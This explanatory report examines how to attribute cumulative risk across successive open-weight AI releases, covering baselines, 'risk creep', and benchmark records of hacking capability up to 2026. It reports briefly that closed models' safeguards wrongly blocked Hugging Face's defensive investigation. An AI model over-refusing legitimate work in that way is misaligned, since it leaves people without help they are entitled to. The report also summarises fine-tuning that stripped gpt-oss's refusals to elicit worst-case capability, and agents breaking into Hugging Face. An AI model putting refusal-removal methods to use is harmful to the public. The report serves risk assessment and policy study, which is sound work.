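# Attributing cumulative risk across successive open-weight AI releases

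## What is marginal risk, and what is it measured against?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the *weights*, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Meta's language model Llama 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL are early examples. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets people use the model through a website or a programming interface. Developers who publish weights face the objection that somebody will use the model for fraud, hacking or help with a biological weapon. A common reply is that the model adds little to the harm people can already do with a search engine, a closed model or an earlier open one. The risk it adds is called its *marginal risk*.

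Each model in a long series can add little risk beyond what was already available, while the series as a whole adds a great deal. Attributing cumulative risk means estimating how much risk the open releases have added together and how much each contributed. The answer depends on the baseline assessors use, and they do not all use the same one.

### Why publication is final

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) counts a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer keeps the code and training data private and restricts who may use the model. Such restrictions are hard to enforce, and the paper cites Meta's release of LLaMA 1 in March 2023 as an example.

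Developers have less control over an open-weight model after release than over a closed one. If customers misuse a closed model, its developer can in principle notice, block their accounts, add a filter or withdraw the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run them on a private computer, where the developer cannot see what they do. The developer can stop offering the file, but existing copies keep working and their owners can share them. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples they choose, to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

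A developer who discovers a danger a month after publishing a model's weights can do little except warn people. An assessment on the day of release therefore has to cover whatever users will do with the weights later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open model built for step-by-step reasoning. If users can use prompts to get around its safeguards, its better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and later fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards further.

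Publishing model weights also has benefits, and without them nobody would need to measure the risk so precisely. Kapoor and colleagues list wider control over how models behave, more competition, faster innovation, better science and more transparency.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Risk management in older industries describes risk by the severity of a harm and its likelihood, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes. *Absolute risk* is the whole level of risk at a given time. Marginal risk is a difference:

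$$\text{marginal risk} = R(\text{world with the model}) - R(\text{baseline without it})$$

Marginal risk depends on which baseline the assessor chooses, so a claim that a model has "low marginal risk" has no definite meaning until the assessor names that baseline.

Assessors mostly prefer the difference because they can estimate it. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is little evidence about their absolute probability, but that a comparison can still be informative. For example, there is no record of AI-assisted epidemics from which to calculate an annual rate, but researchers can give one group of volunteers a model and another group only the internet, set both a relevant task, and compare the results. The difference is the model's *uplift*, meaning how much better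 a person does at a harmful task with the model than with their other tools. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) notes a related difficulty outside catastrophic risk. Organisations that replace an existing process with AI often cannot learn the true outcomes for either system, because those outcomes come late, are too expensive to establish or stay unknown.

To estimate risk from uplift, an assessor also needs to know how many people would attempt the harm, how often they would carry it through, and how much of it existing defences would stop. There is also no agreed limit on how much uplift is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, reports in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that all current thresholds for biological risk are defined in terms of "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and that developers have to judge for themselves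 how much uplift meets that description.

Measuring risk as a difference also isolates the effect of a decision, which a developer wants to know before publishing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends this measure for risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for risks that AI would create, such as a system escaping human control, because these have no earlier level to subtract. It also recommends stating the increase as an amount of harm rather than a percentage, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. This matters a good deal for a series of releases, because if each release adds the same amount of harm, that amount becomes a smaller percentage of the total as the total grows.

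Williams and colleagues cite a precedent for this method from European transport regulation, the principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The comparison fits best where the new system replaces the old one, as when a rail operator scraps an old train and runs a new one in its place. A new open-weight model adds to the earlier models instead of replacing them, because people still have the old weights on their disks.

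### The framework for open models

Judging open models by their marginal risk goes back at least to a policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the brief invited practitioners to compare open models with closed ones or with pre-existing technologies. Kapoor and colleagues then turned the idea into a six-step procedure. The analyst identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources; describes the risk without open models; describes the defences that exist without them; presents evidence of the risk open models add; assesses how hard it would be to defend against that added risk; and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When they applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. In their own trial assessments,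 based on evidence from early 2024, they found a low marginal risk for automated searches for software vulnerabilities and a considerable one for faked sexual images of real people, which open image models had enabled non-experts to make.

The procedure allows more than one baseline. The steps on existing risk and existing defences use a world "absent open foundation models", which means all of them and not just the newest. The step on evidence uses the status quo, which by February 2024 already included Llama 2 and many others. Kapoor and colleagues also allow comparison with other baselines, including "possibly hypothetical" ones. They do not offer the procedure as a complete rule for release decisions, because it does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot by itself make developers coordinate.

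The later *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also advises assessors to compare open releases with existing tools and proprietary models. It treats the added risk as minimal if a model only reproduces abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. It acknowledges that most evaluations still do not systematically measure models against such baselines.

### Three baselines

A *rolling baseline* includes every model already available on the day of release, so it rises whenever somebody releases a stronger one. It suits a developer who wants to know what one more publication would change, and it keeps up with shifting threats. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reserves the phrase "marginal risk assessment" for comparisons with a rolling baseline. Williams and colleagues use "marginal risk" for a difference from any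 baseline, which is the wider and more useful sense. The Forum warns that a rolling baseline may permit "risk creep", in which total risk grows through small additions. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sees some value in comparing a new language model with others, but rejects as "bad risk management policy" any rule that makes an open release depend on comparison with the previous open release. It predicts that such a rule would easily lead to exponential growth in risk. Its reasoning supports growth, but whether that growth would be exponential depends on the size of the additions.

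A *fixed-date baseline* is set at a chosen moment, such as the tools available in 2023. Every later model is compared against the same standard, so a series of small additions shows up as a large difference. The Frontier Model Forum objects that a developer who keeps to an old standard may fall behind others who do not, and that the world changes for reasons unrelated to AI. A stricter version of this baseline excludes AI entirely. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk in scenarios such as phishing, first assuming that attackers make no significant use of AI and then that they all make full use of it. The starting figures come largely from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert review, following the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). The difference between the two estimates is a figure for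 AI as a whole, covering both open and closed models.

A *no-open-release baseline* is an estimate of what the present would be like if nobody had published any weights but closed models and other tools had still advanced. It separates what open publication has added from what would have happened anyway. Its weakness is that assessors have to reconstruct a world nobody can observe.

Invoice fraud shows how far apart the three can be. Fraudsters pose as a supplier and email firms, asking them to send the next payment to a new account. Suppose a developer publishes an open model that writes such emails well, and after its release fraudsters in one country deceive 500 firms a month. Suppose also that the open models of early 2023 were no help with this task. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for real ones.

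| Baseline | What fraudsters can use in it | Firms deceived a month | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling | Everything available today except the new model | 480 | 20 |
| Fixed-date | The tools of early 2023 | 200 | 300 |
| No-open-release | Today's closed models and other software, but no published weights | 300 | 200 |

The model and the actual world are the same in every row. Closed models and other changes account for 100 of the 300 additional firms since early 2023, earlier open models for 180, and the new model for 20. The fixed-date comparison includes all 300. The no-open-release comparison excludes the first 100 and leaves 200, which is the *cumulative open-weight risk*. This is the risk in the actual world minus the risk in the world without open releases. Only the rolling comparison isolates the newest model, by treating the 180 as part of the background.

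A fixed-date baseline can also understate marginal risk. If banks had introduced better checks on changed account details since 2023, the number of deceived firms might have fallen below 200 even though some firms were deceived only because of open models. The fixed-date baseline would then give a negative marginal risk, but the no-open-release baseline would still show the harm because it includes the better checks.

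### Chen and Alaga on the choice of baseline

The fullest treatment of the choice of baseline is a 2025 workshop paper by Michael Chen and Jide Alaga, which distinguishes "pre-AI" from "post-AI" baselines. Williams and colleagues cite it as *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*, but its abstract is titled *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems and includes only, for example, technology at the level of 2023, which makes it close to a fixed-date baseline. A post-AI baseline is a rolling one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The name "pre-AI" is loose because people already had capable language models in 2023, and the cutoff month an assessor chooses can change the result.

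Chen and Alaga reviewed leading AI developers' safety policies and found that they do not consistently specify which baseline they use. In the phishing example, a reader of such a policy could not tell whether a reported "small increase" meant 20 firms or 300. They warn that if developers drift toward post-AI baselines, each model may look safe as an increment while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. A single release with weak safeguards can start this drift by raising the baseline for every other developer, as the Frontier Model Forum also notes.

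They make three recommendations to developers:

- to state whether they use a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline;
- to be more transparent about the factors that drive risk;
- to prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

Stating the baseline takes almost no effort and would remove much confusion. Yet *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) still describes inconsistent baselines, and repeats Chen and Alaga's worry that absolute risk may rise undetected across the field. The advice to prepare to reduce total risk is harder to follow for open-weight models than for closed ones. A company can restrict a closed model when the total gets too high. Once weights are published, the only remaining options are to strengthen defences and hold back the next release, so preparation has to begin before the total reaches the limit.

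Their two baselines also fail to isolate the total effect of open releases. Risk measured against a pre-AI baseline includes the effects of closed models as well as open ones, while risk measured against a post-AI baseline excludes the effects of every earlier open release. A regulator who wants to know what open publication has done needs the figure of 200 firms from the example, which neither baseline gives.

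Even with this figure, the regulator would not know whom to hold accountable for it. Suppose ten developers have each published one model, each model can do everything the earlier ones could, and each added 20 firms on the day it appeared. The tenth developer can correctly say that its release added 20. But if its model had been the only open-weight release, it would have added all 200. If a government decides that 200 is too many, how much of that total should it attribute to each release?

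## How can every release look negligible while the total grows?

Each of the ten developers in the last example could have passed a safety review before publishing. A smaller example shows how. Suppose five developers, A to E, publish one open-weight model each, in that order. We measure risk in units above a fixed-date baseline, where one unit might stand for 100 deceived firms a month. All five follow the same rule, publishing only if the model adds no more than 1.5 units to the risk from what people can already do.

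| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Step | Within the limit of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| D | 3 | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| E | 4 | 5 | 1 | Yes |

A *step* is the risk one release adds to the rolling baseline on the day it appears. Every step here is 1, so every release passes. Risk still ends 5 units above where it began, even though everyone measured correctly and reported honestly.

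Earlier releases also help later ones pass. If each model can do everything the earlier ones can, the strongest published model sets the level of risk. In that case, if A had published and B had not, C's model would have added 2 units and failed. The same model can therefore pass or fail depending on what other developers have already released.

### The steps add up exactly

Write $R_0$ for the risk at the baseline and $R_k$ for the risk after release number $k$. The step of that release is $s_k = R_k - R_{k-1}$. Adding the five steps gives

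$$(R_1 - R_0) + (R_2 - R_1) + \dots + (R_5 - R_4) = R_5 - R_0 = 5$$

Each intermediate level appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the last level and the first. This is called a telescoping sum. Adding up the five assessments would therefore give the right total, even though each one measures only a single step. The mistake is comparing each step with the limit and then starting again from zero.

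If each release is allowed to add at most $L$ units, then $n$ releases can add as much as $nL$. With a limit of 1.5, five releases could add 7.5 units and twenty could add 30. A stricter limit slows the growth but does not stop it. With a limit of 0.1, fifty releases can still add 5 units. A developer could also deliberately split one large release into several small ones to stay under the limit.

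A percentage limit is even looser, because the permitted increase grows with the risk. If each release may raise the current risk by 10%, and each does so in full, risk more than doubles after eight releases. The total grows exponentially, rather than linearly as it would if each release added one unit.

Mistakes in testing accumulate too. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) considers AI systems that perform statistical analyses and change from version to version. Each new version must pass a check on how often it raises false alarms. The paper calculates the chance that at least one version passes when all of them are just above the acceptable rate. With a fixed 95% or 99.5% confidence level for each check, that chance keeps rising as more versions are tested. If the checks err independently, a 5% chance of wrongly passing each bad version makes at least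 one wrong pass more likely than not by the 14th version. With a 0.5% chance, this happens by the 139th. An open-weight model that wrongly passes stays in circulation, whereas a company can withdraw a faulty version of its own software.

### What makes the total grow faster

A limit on the risk each release may add does not limit the number of releases. If ten developers each publish twice a year and each release adds one unit of risk, the total rises by 20 units a year even though every release stays within a limit of 1.5. Developers may also review their models at the same time. Two companies that publish in the same week will probably both have used last month's baseline, so neither review will cover the other model. The measured increases then no longer add up to the total, because the second is not measured from the level the first release reached.

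One developer who ignores the limit can make it ineffective for the others. Suppose that after A's release somebody publishes a model that raises risk from 1 to 4. The models of C and D, which would have failed before that release, now add no risk beyond the new baseline, so they pass. The least responsible company sets the standard for the industry, as in the race to the bottom that Williams and colleagues describe, where companies relax safeguards to match a competitor.

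Even a model that only duplicates an earlier one may add risk. Williams and colleagues set out three conditions under which relaxing safeguards to a competitor's level would leave the risk of misuse unchanged. Criminals would have to know about the existing risky model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They rate the first two as questionable and the third as unlikely. For example, criminals may not use a little-known model that runs only on expensive hardware, but may use an equally capable one from a famous company that is easier to run. The risk of accidents, such as bad medical advice, also depends on how many people use the models. The table of five releases is based on the assumption that the strongest published model alone sets the level of risk. It leaves these effects out, so it probably understates the total.

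That assumption is least likely to hold when models are combined. Jones and colleagues argued in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that models that are each safe alone can enable harm together, and Williams and colleagues draw on it for their third condition. Suppose one model is good at planning a fraud and another at writing the software for it. Each alone raises risk by 1 unit, and together they raise it by 3. The second release has a true step of 2, which exceeds the limit. An assessor who tests the new model alone against the old model alone will find 1 unit for each and conclude that the new one adds nothing. To find the true step, the assessor has to let testers use the new model alongside everything already published.

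Harm can also rise faster than capability. Imagine an attack with five stages, all of which must succeed, and a series of models that complete each stage with a probability of 50%, then 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If the stages are independent, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is the fifth power of those figures:

| Success at each stage | Success of the whole attack | Increase over the previous model |
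|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | – |
| 60% | 8% | 5 points |
| 70% | 17% | 9 points |
| 80% | 33% | 16 points |
| 90% | 59% | 26 points |

A developer who tests individual stages of an attack sees the same ten-point gain at every release, but the gain in completed attacks is more than five times as large at the last release as at the second. A limit on risk would catch this growth, which a limit on test scores would miss. Some gains between releases may also be too small for tests to detect.

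### Who has described the problem

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found high-level agreement that marginal risk is the right way to judge openness, provided that companies or regulators first settle on a stable level of tolerable risk. Otherwise, they may end up in a "boiling frog" scenario, named after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating. If minor risks keep adding up, somebody could unintentionally release an unacceptably dangerous technology. The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also warns that total risk can rise substantially "even if the marginal risk associated with each release appears acceptable".

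The Frontier Model Forum warns of the same process, which it calls *risk creep*. The warning carries some weight because the Forum's members include companies whose own policies use marginal comparisons. The Forum leaves the choice of baseline open and suggests that shared practices would help. One option it mentions is for developers to keep their safety standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline. That would discourage developers from setting weaker standards than the others, but it would not stop risk creep, since the industry baseline can move.

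Williams and colleagues stress that each company can correctly judge its own contribution to be small, yet the rise in total risk may go unnoticed unless a regulator or other body is watching it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls marginal risk a possible "slippery slope" and objects to comparing a new frontier model with every model available, because some widely distributed models already lack adequate safeguards and would make the new one look acceptable.

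Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework advises developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends in capability have shifted the right threshold for release. But it also allows lighter checks for models that are well below the best closed models. As closed models improve, a given level of capability moves from the strictest category to the lightest. A developer could therefore follow the framework faithfully and still contribute to risk creep, unless the periodic review led it to tighten the threshold.

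These warnings are not fully independent, because the framework cites the 2026 Safety Report for the claim that small increases compound, and the Safety Report cites Chen and Alaga. All of them rest on the reasoning above rather than on a measured running total. That reasoning is sound, but it shows only that a series of acceptable steps can produce an unacceptable total, not that this has already happened.

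### The same problem in other fields

Statistical agencies face this problem when they publish data about people. Suppose an employer publishes the average salary of a ten-person team in March, and in April the average for the nine who remain. If nobody else's salary changed, the two averages together reveal the salary of the person who left, although neither average alone reveals anyone's. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) describes the general case, in which reviewers rate each of two datasets as low risk but releasing both causes a catastrophic breach of privacy. It notes that separate "release and forget" reviews used to be standard practice.

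The paper recommends methods that *compose*, meaning that separate analyses of each release are enough to predict an upper bound on the joint risk. Without such a method, an agency must examine each new release together with all earlier ones from the same source, which takes longer each time. Developers of open-weight models have a harder task than an agency that knows what it has published, because they must account for models that other companies built and tested in their own ways.

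*Assessing Statistical Disclosure Risk for Differentially Private, Hierarchical Count Data* (2022) analyzes this for the US census, whose published counts contain deliberate random errors to protect individuals. It measures a release's risk by how much the release strengthens an attacker's belief about a person. The attacker's belief after the first release is the starting point for the second, so the total risk is the product of the risks from the separate releases, as in the telescoping sum but with multiplication instead of addition. If an attacker begins with a 1% belief and three releases each double it, the belief reaches 8%, but a review that starts from the attacker's current knowledge each time reports only a doubling.

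Software upgrades are a simpler case. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) examines tests that allow a new model to replace an old one if it performs at most slightly worse. If the tolerance is one percentage point, ten upgrades can each pass and together lower performance by ten points. The paper lists several remedies, including comparing every release with a fixed reference and keeping a cumulative budget for tolerated losses. It treats these as separate policies, and its experiments cover only single upgrades.

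A standard can drift when each product only has to match the one before. In the United States, for example, a manufacturer can bring many kinds of medical device to market by showing the Food and Drug Administration that the device is substantially equivalent to one already sold. The older device may have qualified in the same way, so nobody has to compare the newest device with the first. DePuy's ASR XL, a hip implant with metal surfaces that move against each other, reached patients by this route. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after too many patients needed a second operation. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the implant's line of predecessors. The parallel with open-weight releases is imperfect, because a new implant is an alternative to the old ones and does not add its risk to theirs in the same patient.

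### Could the total stay flat anyway?

Defences also change while developers publish models. Banks improve their checks, software companies fix vulnerabilities, and DNA synthesis laboratories screen orders. The 2025 Safety Report accepts that such defences could keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable. If defences improve fast enough, five releases that each add 1 unit of risk may leave the total less than 5 units higher.

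The telescoping sum can accommodate this. In the table, nothing happened between releases. In general, the change in risk since the baseline is

$$\text{total change} = \text{sum of the steps} + \text{sum of the changes between releases}$$

Suppose defenders remove one unit of risk in each of the four gaps between the five releases. The steps add 5 units and the gaps remove 4, so risk ends 1 unit above the baseline. But the gaps can also add risk, because people keep finding new uses for a model and removing its safeguards after its release. If each gap adds half a unit, risk ends 7 units above the baseline. All five releases could pass review in either case, so the reviews cannot show that defences are keeping up. Someone would have to track the total to support this objection.

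Better closed models may account for some of the growth in total risk. Suppose closed models alone would have taken risk to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units at the dates of the five releases. Cumulative open-weight risk, the difference that publication makes, would then be 1 unit throughout. Absolute risk would still have climbed to 5, but most of that increase would have happened without any published weights. How far this applies depends on how well closed-model developers prevent misuse, because a more capable closed model does not create the same risk if its developer blocks the people who would abuse it.

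The 2026 Safety Report calls current efforts to make society more resilient to AI "uneven and largely untested", and finds little concrete evidence that most measures work. It considers procedures for responding to cyberattacks relatively mature and tools for detecting AI-generated content still at an early stage. Open models can also help defenders, who can adapt them and run them on their own machines. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the net effect depends on whether defences spread faster than open models improve and reach attackers. By that test, the objection is more plausible for cyberattacks than for faked sexual images, which the 2025 Safety Report says increased significantly because of openly released image generators.

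## What does the record of open-weight releases show so far?

Small increases in risk from successive open-weight releases can add up to a large total. Determining whether they have requires knowing how capable each model was when its developer published it and how much harm people then did with it. Testers can now measure capability fairly well, at least for hacking, but evidence on harm is limited.

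### The releases since 2023

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open language models, dated the leading releases in a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models* (2026). The table lists some of them with their scores on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. Each of its 41 tasks gives the model a known flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model has to turn the flaw into an *exploit*, or working attack, and scores higher the closer it gets to controlling the target.

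| Published | Model | Developer | ExploitBench score | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | – | – |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | – | – |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Meta | – | – |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | – | – |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | – | – |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI | – | – |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.ai | – | – |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 24% | – |
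| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 32% | 8 points |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 54% | 22 points |

The first two scores come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Z.ai reported the third itself, and Baptista and Chen of Reuters noted at the time that nobody had independently verified it.

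These scores begin with GLM-5.2, so they don't show exactly how much models have improved since 2023. But because a score cannot fall below zero, GLM-5.3 can be at most 54 points above LLaMA. About 30 of those points came between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, whose weights were released ten weeks apart. More than half of the total gain on this test since 2023 therefore came in one summer, partly because the test is so hard that earlier models could have improved for years without earning many points on it.

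The measured size of a step also depends on the test, so a developer could truthfully report a small step by choosing the test with the smallest gain. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* lists the company's own figures for GLM-5.3 and its predecessor. The score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, but on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws and confirm that they are real, it rose only from 77.2% to 84.5%. On ExploitGym, the number of tasks completed within a two-hour budget rose from 29 to 105.

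The same test gives somewhat different results when different evaluators run it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published two weeks before the joint test, reported a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, compared with 24% in the joint test. The difference is about a third of Kimi K3's step, but it is far too small to explain the jump to GLM-5.3.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

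The record includes developers' justifications for publishing their models as well as the models' capability scores. OpenAI documented its reasoning for gpt-oss in unusual detail.

Developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refuses dangerous requests, which is of limited use when anyone can train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

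They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and data from experts, and another on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a small computer system to find a hidden piece of text.

They compared the biology result with results from three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and from o3, a closed OpenAI model. They compared the hacking result only with o3's.

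On four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. It generally outscored the other open models, though often only slightly. It was level with Kimi K2 on tacit laboratory knowledge, slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 at finding errors in protocols, and within noise of all three other open models on long written answers. It led them clearly only on a new set of troubleshooting questions, which PhD biologists had written from their own unpublished protocols. In further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

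The hacking version of gpt-oss hardly improved. It scored below o3 on every test, and no model broke into any of the five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker working at home to find flaws in public code might manage that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

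OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind the decision to publish. The first was whether an attacker could train the model to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI's safety group concluded that the model did not reach High even after such training. The second was whether publication would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. The company found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near the same level.

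OpenAI's first question concerns a fixed level of capability, and only its second uses a rolling baseline. Asking both protects against risk creep in a way that a purely marginal test does not, as long as the fixed level is set correctly and the tests can detect when a model reaches it.

The estimate of a small step could be too high or too low. OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same harmful training, so it underestimated what attackers could do with them, which makes gpt-oss look worse by comparison. But OpenAI's training data were limited and its tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss too. Wallace and colleagues call their estimate noisy and point out that test scores don't measure how easy a model is to run or to train further.

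The comparison does not measure progress since 2023, because all three open models in it date from 2025. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of releases could reach high or critical levels "even without any clear step change improvements". OpenAI published this warning in the paper that supported its decision to add a release to the series.

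### Inkling, a year later

In the summer of 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It explained its reasoning on 31 July in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Because neither model was among the most capable anywhere, the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

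The company used three kinds of test. First, its staff tested what the models knew about weapons and hacking and whether they could use that knowledge. Staff also tried direct requests for harmful content, tasks in which the model operates tools, and harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Second, four outside organisations examined Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous weapons and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage by the model. Third, the company fine-tuned the models to bring out their worst capabilities, as OpenAI had done.

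In the internal tests, both models performed in line with other open-weight models. Thinking Machines Lab concluded from all three kinds of test that publication was unlikely to add material risk. It also called the finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". It therefore considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make existing capabilities easier to abuse. This addresses the weakness of treating the strongest published model as the only one that matters, but not the problem of how high the baseline already is.

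That baseline rose considerably between the two decisions. In August 2025, gpt-oss could not get through any of OpenAI's five simulated networks without hints, even after being trained for the purpose, and four of the five were easy. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. Because the networks are different, the two results don't show exactly how much capability increased. Still, under the same promise to be no more dangerous than existing open models, a developer could release a model in July 2026 that was much better at hacking than one it could have released in August 2025.

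### How far behind are open models?

A developer can also compare its model with closed ones, and the result depends on how far open models lag behind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the lag is six months to a year for capabilities in general.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a shorter gap for hacking. AISI tested models on 70 separate tasks, some of which a person with some technical background could do and others of which need an expert. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer attacks through simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open models released between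 January and September 2025.

CAISI independently reached a similar result, placing GLM-5.2's hacking ability near that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall ability near that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Some private firms rated it higher. Graphistry and Semgrep found it on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). On ExploitBench, however, CAISI scored two of those models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, at 38.1% and 40.7%, nearly double GLM-5.2's score. Much of the disagreement probably arises because finding a flaw and building an attack from it are different skills.

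A lag of a few months can also mean a large gap in capability. AISI counts the improvements that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought in April 2026 among the largest it has seen since it began testing. In July, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, the best closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in about 20 of 41 attempts, while Kimi K3 never achieved it.

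Whether Kimi K3 added risk depends on which model it is compared with. It added none relative to the best closed models, which were far better at every task in the joint test. But it scored 8 points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, and its average attack on the simulated network reached step 17, up from step 11. The choice of comparison matters because AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, while the public gets them with the safeguards on. A criminal who can't use a closed model for an attack gains from Kimi K3, even though the closed models are better at hacking.

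An open-weight release can also make attacks much cheaper without improving the best available attack, and comparing scores would not show this change. An AISI attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro was worse at that attack but about as good as Opus 4.5 on AISI's separate tasks. On the separate tasks that both models always solved, it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

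Defenders also benefit from open-weight models. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because closed models' safeguards wrongly classified its work as an attack and blocked it. One of the open models was GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argued that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that had assessed GLM-5.2's safety, called that overstated. The incident gives Delangue some support because an open model did help, but one investigation at a company full of AI specialists is weak evidence about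 how much open models would help hospitals or small firms.

### GLM-5.3 and the largest step

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it decided to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days early (noze, *GLM-5.3*). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI's and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models.

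Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2's base model more training on a wider range of tasks. By Z.ai's figures, this more than doubled the ExploitBench score, whereas OpenAI had found a year earlier that extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. OpenAI's result therefore doesn't show that the danger of published weights is largely fixed at release. A well-funded group with GLM-5.2's weights could in principle have done some of the same work, although Z.ai also had its own training software and inside knowledge of the model.

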